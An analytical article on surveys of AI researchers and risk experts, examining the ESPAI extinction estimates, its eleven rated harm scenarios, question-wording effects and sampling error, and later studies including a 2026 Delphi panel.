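In 2023, more than 1,500 researchers with recent publications at leading venues gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That number holds however the roughly 15,000 who did not respond would have answered, even if the response bias was strong. It is good evidence that concern about extreme outcomes extends well beyond the safety field, but weaker evidence about the exact median for all AI researchers.

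### Who paid

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Both also fund work on existential risk from AI, so critics might suspect that AI Impacts had a reason to produce worrying results. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, encouraged the 2022 project and was expected to support it, but FTX went bankrupt first.

AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little need to please anyone. It also points out that much of the money went to respondents, and argues that it would make little sense to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the funder.

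This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate distortion. But organizers who share their funders' concerns may still choose questions and examples that reflect those concerns, without intending to influence anyone. For instance, the question about the overall effects of HLMI gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, which could prompt respondents to think of extinction when they otherwise wouldn't have.

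Outsiders can check some of this because AI Impacts has published its questions and the anonymized answers, and it registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance. It also tested new questions by interviewing AI researchers and students, which should have exposed some confusing wording. These steps make hidden changes to the results unlikely, though they don't guarantee that the questions are neutral.

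### How much the wording matters

The surveys themselves provide some of the strongest evidence against taking their numbers literally. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about HLMI in two formats. Some respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second, although both formats measured the same belief.

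AI Impacts found an even larger gap when it asked about jobs. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they were 69 years apart.

The median answers on extinction were more consistent. Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), dividing 100% among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in both years, the same as for the general extinction question. AI Impacts takes this agreement as a sign that the result is robust.

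The means agree less well. In 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question was 16.2%. One would expect the first to be higher, because "extremely bad" can include more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist. The question format may explain the difference, since a person dividing 100% among five outcomes can raise the worst one only by lowering others, while a person filling in a single box has no such constraint. The mean for extremely bad outcomes had also fallen from 14% in 2022, although the extinction answers stayed almost the same.

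A different team, led by Baobao Zhang, asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question in 2019, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The team changed some of the wording and definitions, so the difference from 5% may not reflect a change in opinion, but it shows that the median for this population isn't always 5%.

All of these questions asked for percentages, which may push answers up. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting study, some college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million than those of people asked in the usual way.

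AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would most naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to write a tiny number. AI Impacts knows of no replication of the tournament result, and nobody has shown that the lower answers were more accurate.

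These points count against the idea that people had a tiny probability in mind and rounded it up. They are less convincing if people had no number in mind and worked one out when asked. People might then take a box followed by a percent sign to mean that the answer should be between 1 and 100, and a list of lightning strikes and other rare events to mean that it should be much smaller. AI Impacts varied the cause and the deadline in its extinction questions but always asked for a percentage, so the agreement among its medians does not test for this effect. Machine learning researchers work with probabilities more than most people and may be less easily influenced, but a direct test would require giving some of them the list instead.

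### A forecast compared with events

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers could be wrong about the future. Grace and colleagues warn that experts have often made poor forecasts about their own subjects, and that AI researchers' answers differ so much that many of the answers must be far from the truth. AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway, though neither makes the forecasts more accurate. The answers contradict the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and governments have to act on somebody's guesses because no reliable model exists.

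Nobody can yet check the extinction answers, but it is becoming possible to check some of the other forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, could "solve one without more input from humans". Its examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The task would count as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to.

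About 250 people received each question of this type. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance that the task would be feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem.

Three years later, AI helped solve one of the Millennium problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians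 verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The proof does not meet AI Impacts' condition that humans give no further input, because Alpöge guided the search. He began with an easier setting and then moved to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, but the proof does not show that Claude could have proved the theorem alone.

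The forecast still looks much too slow. OpenAI had already released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, in September 2026. For 2050 to be a good estimate, AI systems that can already contribute crucial steps to such proofs would have to keep needing human guidance for roughly two more decades.

This is one of 39 tasks, and the Riemann proof is an obvious reason to single it out. Some tasks on any long list will be completed earlier than expected. A 50% chance by 2050 also leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result does not prove that the respondents were badly calibrated. But expecting 27 years for something that took three is a large error on a question close to their own field, and it is a reason to distrust their dates for other advanced abilities.

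It does not show whether 5% is too high or too low for extinction. The general and control questions have no deadline, so being wrong about when AI becomes powerful would not necessarily change a respondent's answer. Some respondents might raise their estimates if they learned that they had less time to prepare, while others might be reassured by how people had used the new systems so far. The published answers come from October 2023, when respondents as a group thought AI was decades away from solving such problems by itself.

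## The eleven scenarios rated in 2023

The extinction questions covered only the worst outcomes. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked ML authors about a wider range of harms, from deepfakes to people spending less time together, and misinformation ranked highest.

### The question

Each participant saw eleven scenarios and was asked, as Grace and colleagues describe it, "how much concern each deserved in the next thirty years". The possible answers were "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" and "extreme concern". The 1,345 respondents answered in October 2023.

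Participants could add a scenario under "other", or answer "I don't understand". Grace and colleagues removed the "I don't understand" answers, which numbered between 2 and 22 per scenario, less than 2% in every case. AI Impacts also held test interviews beforehand, which makes gross misunderstandings less likely, although two people who both find a sentence clear can still picture different events.

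The order of the questions also matters. According to AI Impacts, half of respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. These are presumably the people who rated the scenarios, so the survey had not prompted them to compare deepfakes with extinction.

The question is about how much concern a scenario deserves, which is slightly different from how worried the respondent feels. A researcher might think society should take biased hiring software very seriously without worrying about it personally. AI Impacts, which organized the survey, blurs this distinction on its results page by writing that participants rated "their level of concern".

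### The ratings

The table lists the scenarios in the same order as the chart in the journal article, starting with the scenario most often rated "extreme". The wording closely follows the chart's, but the longest items are slightly shortened.

| Place by "extreme" | Scenario | Example in the question | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information | Deepfakes | 86% |
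| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | None | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | None | 73% |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by disproportionally benefiting certain individuals | None | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools | Engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse | Discrimination by gender or race in hiring | 30% to 71% |
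| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | The system develops and uses something powerful, probably weapons | 30% to 71% |
| 8 | People interact less with other humans because they spend more time with AI systems | None | 30% to 71% |
| 9 | Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | None | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions | None | 30% to 71% |
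| 11 | Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives | None | 30% to 71% |

The chart's label for the seventh scenario breaks off after "powerful". The missing word is probably "weapons", because Grace and colleagues list autonomous weapons among the topics the survey covered.

Grace and colleagues show the share choosing each of the four levels as bars without numbers. In the text, they give the combined share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" for only six scenarios. For the other five, they report that this share was above 30%, and it cannot have been higher than the 71% for inequality, which ranked fifth. Readers can calculate exact figures for each level from the anonymized answers AI Impacts has published.

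Even the lowest-rated scenario seemed serious to more than 30% of the 1,345 participants, or at least 404 people. In a January 2024 blog post, AI Impacts put this minimum slightly higher, at a third of participants.

Two of the scenarios involve AI systems with wrong goals: one ends in a catastrophe, and the other is a shift of power from humans to machines. They ranked seventh and tenth by "extreme" answers, and neither is in the top five by the combined share. Grace and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their preprint that more than half of respondents thought six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. If exactly six did, only one scenario outside the top five passed 50%, so at least one of the two wrong-goals scenarios did not. The sixth may well have been biased AI, which had the next most "extreme" answers, but it could have fallen short if few respondents chose "substantial".

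### How the order depends on the statistic

Grace and colleagues rank the scenarios by the combined share for the top two levels in the text, and by the share for "extreme" alone in the chart. The same five scenarios lead both rankings, in a slightly different order.

| Scenario | Place by top two levels | Place by "extreme" alone |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 2 | 2 |
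| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 3 (tied) | 5 |
| Authoritarian control | 3 (tied) | 3 |
| Inequality | 5 | 4 |
| Catastrophe from wrongly set goals | 6 to 11 | 7 |
| AI with wrong goals reducing humans' role | 6 to 11 | 10 |

Among the top five scenarios, dangerous groups gaining powerful tools changes rank the most between the "extreme" share and the combined "substantial" and "extreme" share. Fewer ML authors rated it an "extreme" concern than gave inequality that rating, but its combined share was about 2 points higher. It must therefore have had at least 2 points more "substantial" answers, give or take rounding.

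By share of "extreme" answers, the wrong-goals scenario about catastrophe ranks seventh and the one about humans' reduced role ranks tenth. By combined share, both must rank between sixth and eleventh, though the published figures don't give their exact places. Neither is in the top five under either ranking.

Each statistic discards some information. The combined share treats "substantial" and "extreme" as the same answer, while the other ranking treats "substantial" as if it were "no concern". An invented example shows how much this can matter:

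| | Extreme | Substantial | A little | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Scenario B | 25% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

A has the larger share of "extreme" answers (40% to 25%), but B has the larger share in the top two levels combined (75% to 60%). Averaging the answers does not settle which should rank first, because the result depends on how many points each level gets. If the four levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, B averages 1.95 and A averages 1.70. If "extreme" counts as 10 points instead, because respondents meant something far worse than "substantial", A averages 4.5 and B averages 3.7. The survey did not tell respondents how far apart the levels were, so no set of points is the correct one.

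A scenario would rank first under any sensible set of points if it had the most "extreme" answers, the largest combined share and the fewest "no concern" answers. False information meets the first two conditions, so its lead depends less on the choice of points than the order of the scenarios below it does.

### Sampling error

The percentages would have been slightly different if other researchers had answered. For a share p of n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is

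1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the 73% who were concerned about dangerous groups, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,345) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, which gives a range of about 70.6% to 75.4%. Leaving out 22 people who did not understand a scenario would not change the rounded margin. The margin covers only chance, not any difference in views between people who answered the survey and people who ignored the invitation.

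The margin for inequality, at 71%, is also 2.4 points, so the two ranges overlap. That overlap is a poor test of the difference between them, because the same people rated both scenarios. If the sample happened to include unusually many people who find everything about AI concerning, both percentages would be too high, but the gap between them might still be about right.

Only people who treat the two scenarios differently affect the gap. Let b be the share who gave one of the top two answers for dangerous groups but not for inequality, and c the share who did the reverse. The gap is b − c, and its margin of error is

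1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Grace and colleagues do not report b and c, but the gap of 2 points and the two percentages limit what they can be.

| How the two answers are related | b | c | Margin for the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 2% | 0% | 0.7 points |
| Moderately similar (correlation about 0.5) | 11% | 9% | 2.4 points |
| Unrelated | 21% | 19% | 3.4 points |
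| As different as possible | 29% | 27% | 4.0 points |

The gap is larger than its margin only if b and c add up to less than about 14%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.65 or more. Some correlation is likely, since people who are worried about AI in general will tend to give high ratings throughout. The published answers are enough to determine whether it is that strong. AI Impacts also released the code for a reanalysis of the survey in December 2024.

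The top two places don't depend on the correlation. False information leads manipulation of public opinion by 7 points, with a margin of at most 3.1, and manipulation leads the next two scenarios by 6 points, with a margin of at most 3.7, so chance probably doesn't explain the first and second places. The published percentages can't establish an order among dangerous groups, authoritarian control and inequality. For example, the 2-point gap between engineered viruses and inequality is too small to show that researchers are more concerned about the viruses.

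Sampling error, about 2.7 points for results near 50%, also affects claims about majorities. The 47% for people becoming economically powerless is just far enough below half to be a minority view among researchers like those who answered. A result of 49% or 51% would be too close to half to show whether most such researchers held the view.

### Overlaps and gaps in the list

The two leading scenarios are both about information, and someone worried about a flood of fake videos before an election could reasonably rate both as "extreme". Respondents rated each scenario separately, so this doesn't lower the ratings of the others, but it gives the same worry two of the top five places. A list with one item on information and two on biological and chemical weapons might have produced quite a different top five, even if everyone's opinions were the same.

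It is also unclear who is doing the manipulating in the second scenario. "AI systems manipulate" could describe a government using chatbots to spread propaganda, a recommendation system that shifts opinions as a side effect of maximizing clicks, or an AI system influencing people for its own ends. The last could be a step toward loss of control. Some of the 79% may have had it in mind, in which case the two wrong-goals scenarios don't capture all the concern about AI systems acting against human wishes.

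The two wrong-goals scenarios also overlap, since an AI system that took power from humans and then caused a disaster would fit both. The share of people who rated at least one of them as a substantial or extreme concern could be much larger than the share for either one. If the shares were 50% and 40%, for example, the share concerned about at least one could be anywhere from 50%, if everyone in the smaller group were also in the larger one, to 90%, if nobody were in both.

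Many of the scenarios combine a cause with a harm. To rate "near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless", a respondent has to consider both whether automation will go that far within thirty years and whether it would leave people without power or income. Someone who expects full automation but also generous public payments might choose "no concern", and so might someone who expects most jobs to survive. The first scenario hardly requires a forecast, because it describes only AI making false information easy to spread, which was already true in 2023. Respondents have to imagine the damage themselves. The scenario about dangerous groups similarly covers making the tools but not using them.

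In the scenario closest to an AI takeover, AI systems "reduce the role of humans in making decisions". This mild wording could mean a permanent loss of control over the future or a bank that lets software approve its loans. The extinction questions used a much stronger phrase, "permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who was very worried about takeover might therefore still give this scenario a moderate rating.

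The list omits several serious possibilities. No scenario mentions human extinction, although "catastrophe" could include it. None is about AI making a war between countries more likely or more destructive, which was one of the five named scenarios in the 2021 survey of safety researchers. The list also omits accidents caused by ordinary software errors, and companies becoming too powerful to regulate.

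Respondents could fill these gaps under "other", but only 115 did. Of these, 75% gave their addition one of the top two ratings, which is about 86 people, or 6% of everyone who received the question. The 75% covers only people who chose to add something, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for the other scenarios, although it would rank third among them.

### Wording and examples

Four of the scenarios include an example, which may have influenced the ratings. The example "engineered viruses" could have raised a rating by making the vague phrase "powerful tools" immediately frightening. It could also have lowered the rating by drawing respondents' attention away from cyberattacks, which they may find more plausible. AI Impacts did not test for these effects by showing some people the scenarios without examples.

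It did run a test of this kind on another question, about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. All respondents saw four examples of such research, and half of those surveyed in 2023 saw a fifth, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers (p = 0.56, with 1,329 people). This is mildly reassuring, but adding a fifth example to a list of four is a small change, and a scenario's only example could matter more.

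Public polls from the same year suggest that the severity of the wording matters. Grace and colleagues compare their results on unemployment with those of three US polls:

| Survey | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | A reduction in the number of jobs | 75% expected it |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Mass unemployment | 68% concerned |
| YouGov | Replacement of jobs | 50% concerned |
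| ESPAI | Near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless | 47% gave one of the top two ratings |

Grace and colleagues suggest that people may consider the more extreme scenarios less likely, which could explain part of the differences. This fits the top and bottom rows but not the middle two, since more people worried about "mass unemployment" than about "replacement of jobs", which sounds milder. The polls used different samples and answer scales, and Gallup asked what people expected, so wording is only one of several possible explanations.

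The groups were closer on misinformation. About 80% of the voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll considered it an important concern, and 85% of the people YouGov surveyed were concerned about deepfakes, the most common worry on its list. The ML authors' figure was almost the same, at 86%. They may have reached this view independently through their expertise, or both groups may have been reacting to the same news stories, so the 86% is weak evidence of special technical insight into misinformation.

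### What a high rating might mean

Grace and colleagues caution that a high rating may mean a scenario seems likely, disastrous, or both. The thirty-year limit probably favored harms that already existed. The respondents' combined forecasts put HLMI within those thirty years but the automation of every occupation in the next century, with only a 10% chance of it by 2037. The two automation scenarios ranked ninth and eleventh by "extreme" answers. Someone who expected most jobs to last into the next century had good reason to rate them low, however bad the results might eventually be.

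Low perceived probability may also explain why scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked low. The survey also asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance, while 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Many ML authors seem to have expected AI to surprise people without expecting it to seek power, which would make a takeover within thirty years look improbable.

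ML authors took wrong goals more seriously when the survey explained the problem. AI Impacts showed some of them the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AI system may push anything left out of its goals to an extreme, even if people care about it, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the 1,322 people who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 14% said it was unimportant or not real. These answers don't contradict the scenario ratings, because a problem can be important for researchers without being one of the greatest dangers of the next thirty years. But they suggest that a short label such as "wrong goals" may draw a weaker response than a full argument.

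The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that "worries are in all the wrong places". He was surprised that deepfakes came first in a survey about machines that could outperform humans at everything. He also thought the ratings contradicted the extinction answers, because anyone who gave extinction a 10% chance should be extremely concerned about it. He suggested that respondents may have named the concerns that are socially expected of them, or may have taken "concerning" to refer only to present-day AI.

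The second explanation is plausible because the scenario question came before any mention of extinction. The contradiction is harder to establish. None of the eleven scenarios was extinction, and respondents could rate any number of them "extreme". Someone who expected a 10% chance of extinction could give that rating to both deepfakes and a catastrophe from wrongly set goals, even if more people chose deepfakes overall. To show a contradiction, one would have to find individuals who gave extinction a high probability but expressed little concern about any scenario that could lead to it. The published data allow this check, because nearly everyone who rated the scenarios also answered a question about extinction.

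### How the abstract and the press summarized the ratings

In the preprint's abstract, Grace and colleagues gave false information, authoritarian control and worsened inequality as examples of the six majority concerns. These three ranked first, joint third and fifth by the combined share. The journal version's abstract kept the same examples but replaced the number six with "and other scenarios". Neither abstract mentions manipulation of public opinion, which ranked second, or dangerous groups with tools such as engineered viruses, which tied for third.

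Press reports mostly gave the ratings less space than the extinction estimates. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This merges the general extinction question, which had a median of 5%, with the control question, which had a higher median. Gizmodo described the ratings more accurately, reporting that more than 80% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about misinformation. It also mentioned engineered viruses.

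A picture caption in the same article listed seven majority concerns, one more than the preprint's abstract. The extra one may be "other". Thezvi's comments on the preprint's chart suggest that the chart included this option, and its 75% would look like a majority to anyone who didn't know that only 115 people had used it.

The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* described disinformation and deepfakes as "particularly threatening" in the eyes of researchers, and disruption of the labor market as "less risky". Both phrases describe the size of a risk, but respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserved. The second phrase is also too broad, because respondents rated two outcomes of near-full automation and no scenario in which AI destroyed, say, a fifth of all jobs. TIME (2024), in an article about Grace, stayed closer to the question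 by describing eleven negative scenarios over the next thirty years, but it also misstated the rating, as a measure of how concerned the researchers themselves were.

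## Later expert surveys of concern, likelihood and severity

Later surveys have mostly asked about likelihood, severity or respondents' greatest worries instead of using the ESPAI's question about concern. In the most detailed, a study of 272 AI risk specialists published in June 2026, misinformation ranked fifth by expected severity. Misaligned AI ranked lower, although the specialists thought it was more likely than misinformation to cause a catastrophe.

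### Likelihood and impact rated separately

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* came out in 2024, but the survey's organizers recruited respondents in October 2023, the same month as the ESPAI. They emailed 8,000 people who had published at ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS in the previous three years and offered $50 for ten minutes of their time. Of these, 120 agreed to take part and 118 finished. The organizers also recruited 400 registered US voters online. Both groups rated how likely each of 18 scenarios was in the next decade or two, and how much impact it would have on society.

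Two of the scenarios are about misinformation. In one, "knowledge deterioration", society can no longer tell which information is true or reliable. In the other, an adversary uses AI-generated falsehoods to destabilize a country or swing an election. The scenario closest to loss of control is a dystopia in which very advanced AI takes over from the world's governments and rules in a way that most people find unacceptable.

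The clearest contrast is between three classes of scenario:

| Class | Scenarios | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Knowledge deterioration, failure of safety systems | Medium | Medium |
| Economic | Monopolies, economic instability, financial meltdown | Medium | Medium |
| Existential | AI-run dystopia, collapse of civilization, extinction | Low | High |

The existential scenarios rank below the economic ones on likelihood and above them on impact. Voters' answers had the same pattern. The difference was about 15 times its standard error for likelihood and about 11 times for impact, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

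This helps explain the 2023 ranking, since the respondents came from much the same population. ML authors may have rated the wrong-goals scenarios low in the ESPAI because they thought a takeover was much less likely than widespread deepfakes, even if they also thought it would be far worse.

The evidence from the experts is thin, however. Their response rate was 1.5%, a tenth of the ESPAI's, so people with unusual views could easily have affected the results. Every slider also started at zero, which may have pulled answers down. Some of the impact questions had nearly obvious answers, since few people would rate the impact of human extinction on society as "moderate".

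The ratings also show which scenarios people treat as similar. Experts who gave the AI-run dystopia a high impact rating tended to give high ratings to the collapse of civilization (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is the maximum) and to extinction (0.73). Ratings for the two misinformation scenarios also tended to rise and fall together. This supports the suspicion that the ESPAI's two highest-ranked scenarios, both about information, partly measured the same worry.

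Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both scales, and they also thought the existential scenarios were more likely than experts did. Worry about AI taking over therefore extends beyond safety researchers. The organizers could not tell which group was more accurate. Experts might play down dangers they are helping to create, and voters might overreact to vivid subjects such as terrorism.

### The single greatest worry

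Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about the team's 2025 preprint.

The blog post's title claims more than the survey supports. The 3%, or roughly 120 people, are those who put existential risk first, and others may worry about it too. Even if another 40% considered it their second greatest worry, the question would still produce a figure of 3%.

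The result is also compatible with the ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about a smaller harm they consider almost certain.

An open question lets respondents name whatever is on their minds, whereas the choice and wording of the ESPAI's eleven scenarios could steer them. But the researchers must then sort thousands of free-text answers into categories. They might count "We could lose control of these systems" as existential risk or put it in another category, so the share who worry most about loss of control could be higher than 3%. Even so, the figure is strong evidence that few AI researchers think of extinction first when asked what worries them.

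### How the 2026 Delphi study worked

A Delphi study is an expert survey in several rounds, in which participants see others' anonymous answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran from September to November 2025. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Between rounds, participants could see charts of the group's answers and read one another's reasons. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

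Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk and governance. The panel was much broader than the group of safety researchers who divided the risk among scenarios in 2020. It included specialists in privacy, discrimination and environmental harm, risk managers at banks, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Only nine members said they worked at a frontier AI company.

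Participants considered 24 risks, which an earlier project had distilled from 74 existing lists. For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. They answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. The definitions of the levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
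|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
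| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that becomes locked in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, participants were to use the highest level that applied. They answered once for a "business as usual" future with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

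At the end, participants saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. The study therefore ranked the risks separately by average severity, by the probability of a catastrophe and by the share of participants who chose each one as a top concern.

### Where misinformation and misalignment ranked

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment. Almost all the figures are from Saeri and colleagues. The 18% for misalignment in the last column is from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026).

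| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic measures | Share who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 21.6% or less |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or less |
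| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% | About 18% |

False information is in the top five only by average severity. At least seven risks have a higher probability of catastrophe. Five are in the table, and the others are environmental harm, at 17% according to PPC Land, and governance failure, at about 14%.

Misalignment ranks sixth or lower by average severity. By probability of catastrophe, it ranks behind at least three other risks and is roughly level with competitive dynamics and environmental harm. Its 17% probability is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' report that pragmatic measures would lower the probability by 8 percentage points to 9%. Allowing for rounding, the original probability must be between about 16% and 18%.

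Many of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The first and fifth risks by average severity differ by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The 95% interval for false information's probability of catastrophe is 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The interval for power centralization is 12.1% to 24.8%. The panel probably considered misalignment more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, but misalignment's exact place among the leading risks is unclear.

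Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) listed the five risks with the highest average severity as if they also had the highest probabilities of catastrophe. It included the risk of false information, which had a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, but left out misalignment and environmental harm, at about 17% each. The article also opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although a financial loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

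### Why average severity and the chance of catastrophe differ

To calculate a risk's average severity, one multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results:

average severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

A risk that is almost certain to do moderate or severe harm can therefore score higher than one that might do very little but is more likely to end in catastrophe. Two invented risks show how this works:

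| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | 2% | 8% | 40% | 38% | 12% | 3.50 |
| Uncertain risk | 12% | 15% | 26% | 30% | 17% | 3.25 |

The steady risk resembles false information, which is already causing harm. The uncertain risk resembles misalignment, about which the panel disagreed strongly. Some participants thought it could become catastrophic very quickly, while others thought it implausible with current kinds of AI because such systems have no goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization among the risks whose severity ratings varied most. They suggest that estimates for these risks are hard to calibrate because there is no historical record.

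The average also treats the steps between levels as equal, even though the financial thresholds rise about a hundredfold or more from one level to the next. If each level counted for only ten times as much as the one below it (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points), the steady risk would score about 1,620 and the uncertain risk about 2,030, reversing their order. The probabilities of catastrophe are therefore much more useful than the averages to someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

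### The top three concerns

Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each would have received 12.5%, so even the leading risks were chosen only about twice as often as they would have been by chance.

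Misalignment was outside the top five. PPC Land gives a figure of 18% for it, which is plausible but needs some caution, because the same article names fraud and scams as the panel's top concern, while Saeri and colleagues name weapons and cyberattacks.

The percentages also seem to come from fewer people than the 272 in the study's title, since no whole number out of 272 gives 21.6%. The only total between 200 and 272 that fits all the published percentages is 213, which is close to the number who finished the third round. With 213 respondents, the margin of error for a share of about 22% is 5.6 percentage points. The gap between first and fifth place is 5.2 points, so another sample could easily have produced a different order within the top five.

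The way the list divides up the subject matters more. Misinformation is spread over three of the 24 risks:

- False information covers AI systems that produce or spread falsehoods by accident.
- Disinformation and influence covers people who use AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship.
- Loss of consensus reality covers personalized misinformation that leaves people without a shared view of the world.

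Each participant could choose only three risks, so similar risks competed with each other, unlike in the ESPAI. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of participants chose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both, depending on how many chose both. Anyone who chose false information but neither of these would add to that share. Misinformation in the broad sense could therefore have been the panel's most common concern, even though no single risk about it came first.

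Loss of control has the same problem. The dangerous capabilities category covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through deception, cyberattacks or copying themselves, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. Someone worried about an AI takeover could reasonably choose this risk, misalignment or both. Between about 22% and 40% of participants chose at least one of these two risks, though some of them must have been thinking of misuse. A third option, loss of human agency, covers people handing over important decisions to AI. Misalignment's place outside the top five therefore understates how many participants were worried about losing control, but the published shares don't show by how much.

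### Different experts rated different risks

Participants rated severity only for the risks in which they claimed expertise. Misalignment had 125 raters, dangerous capabilities 120, weapons and cyberattacks 84, power centralization 80, false information 71 and environmental harm 34.

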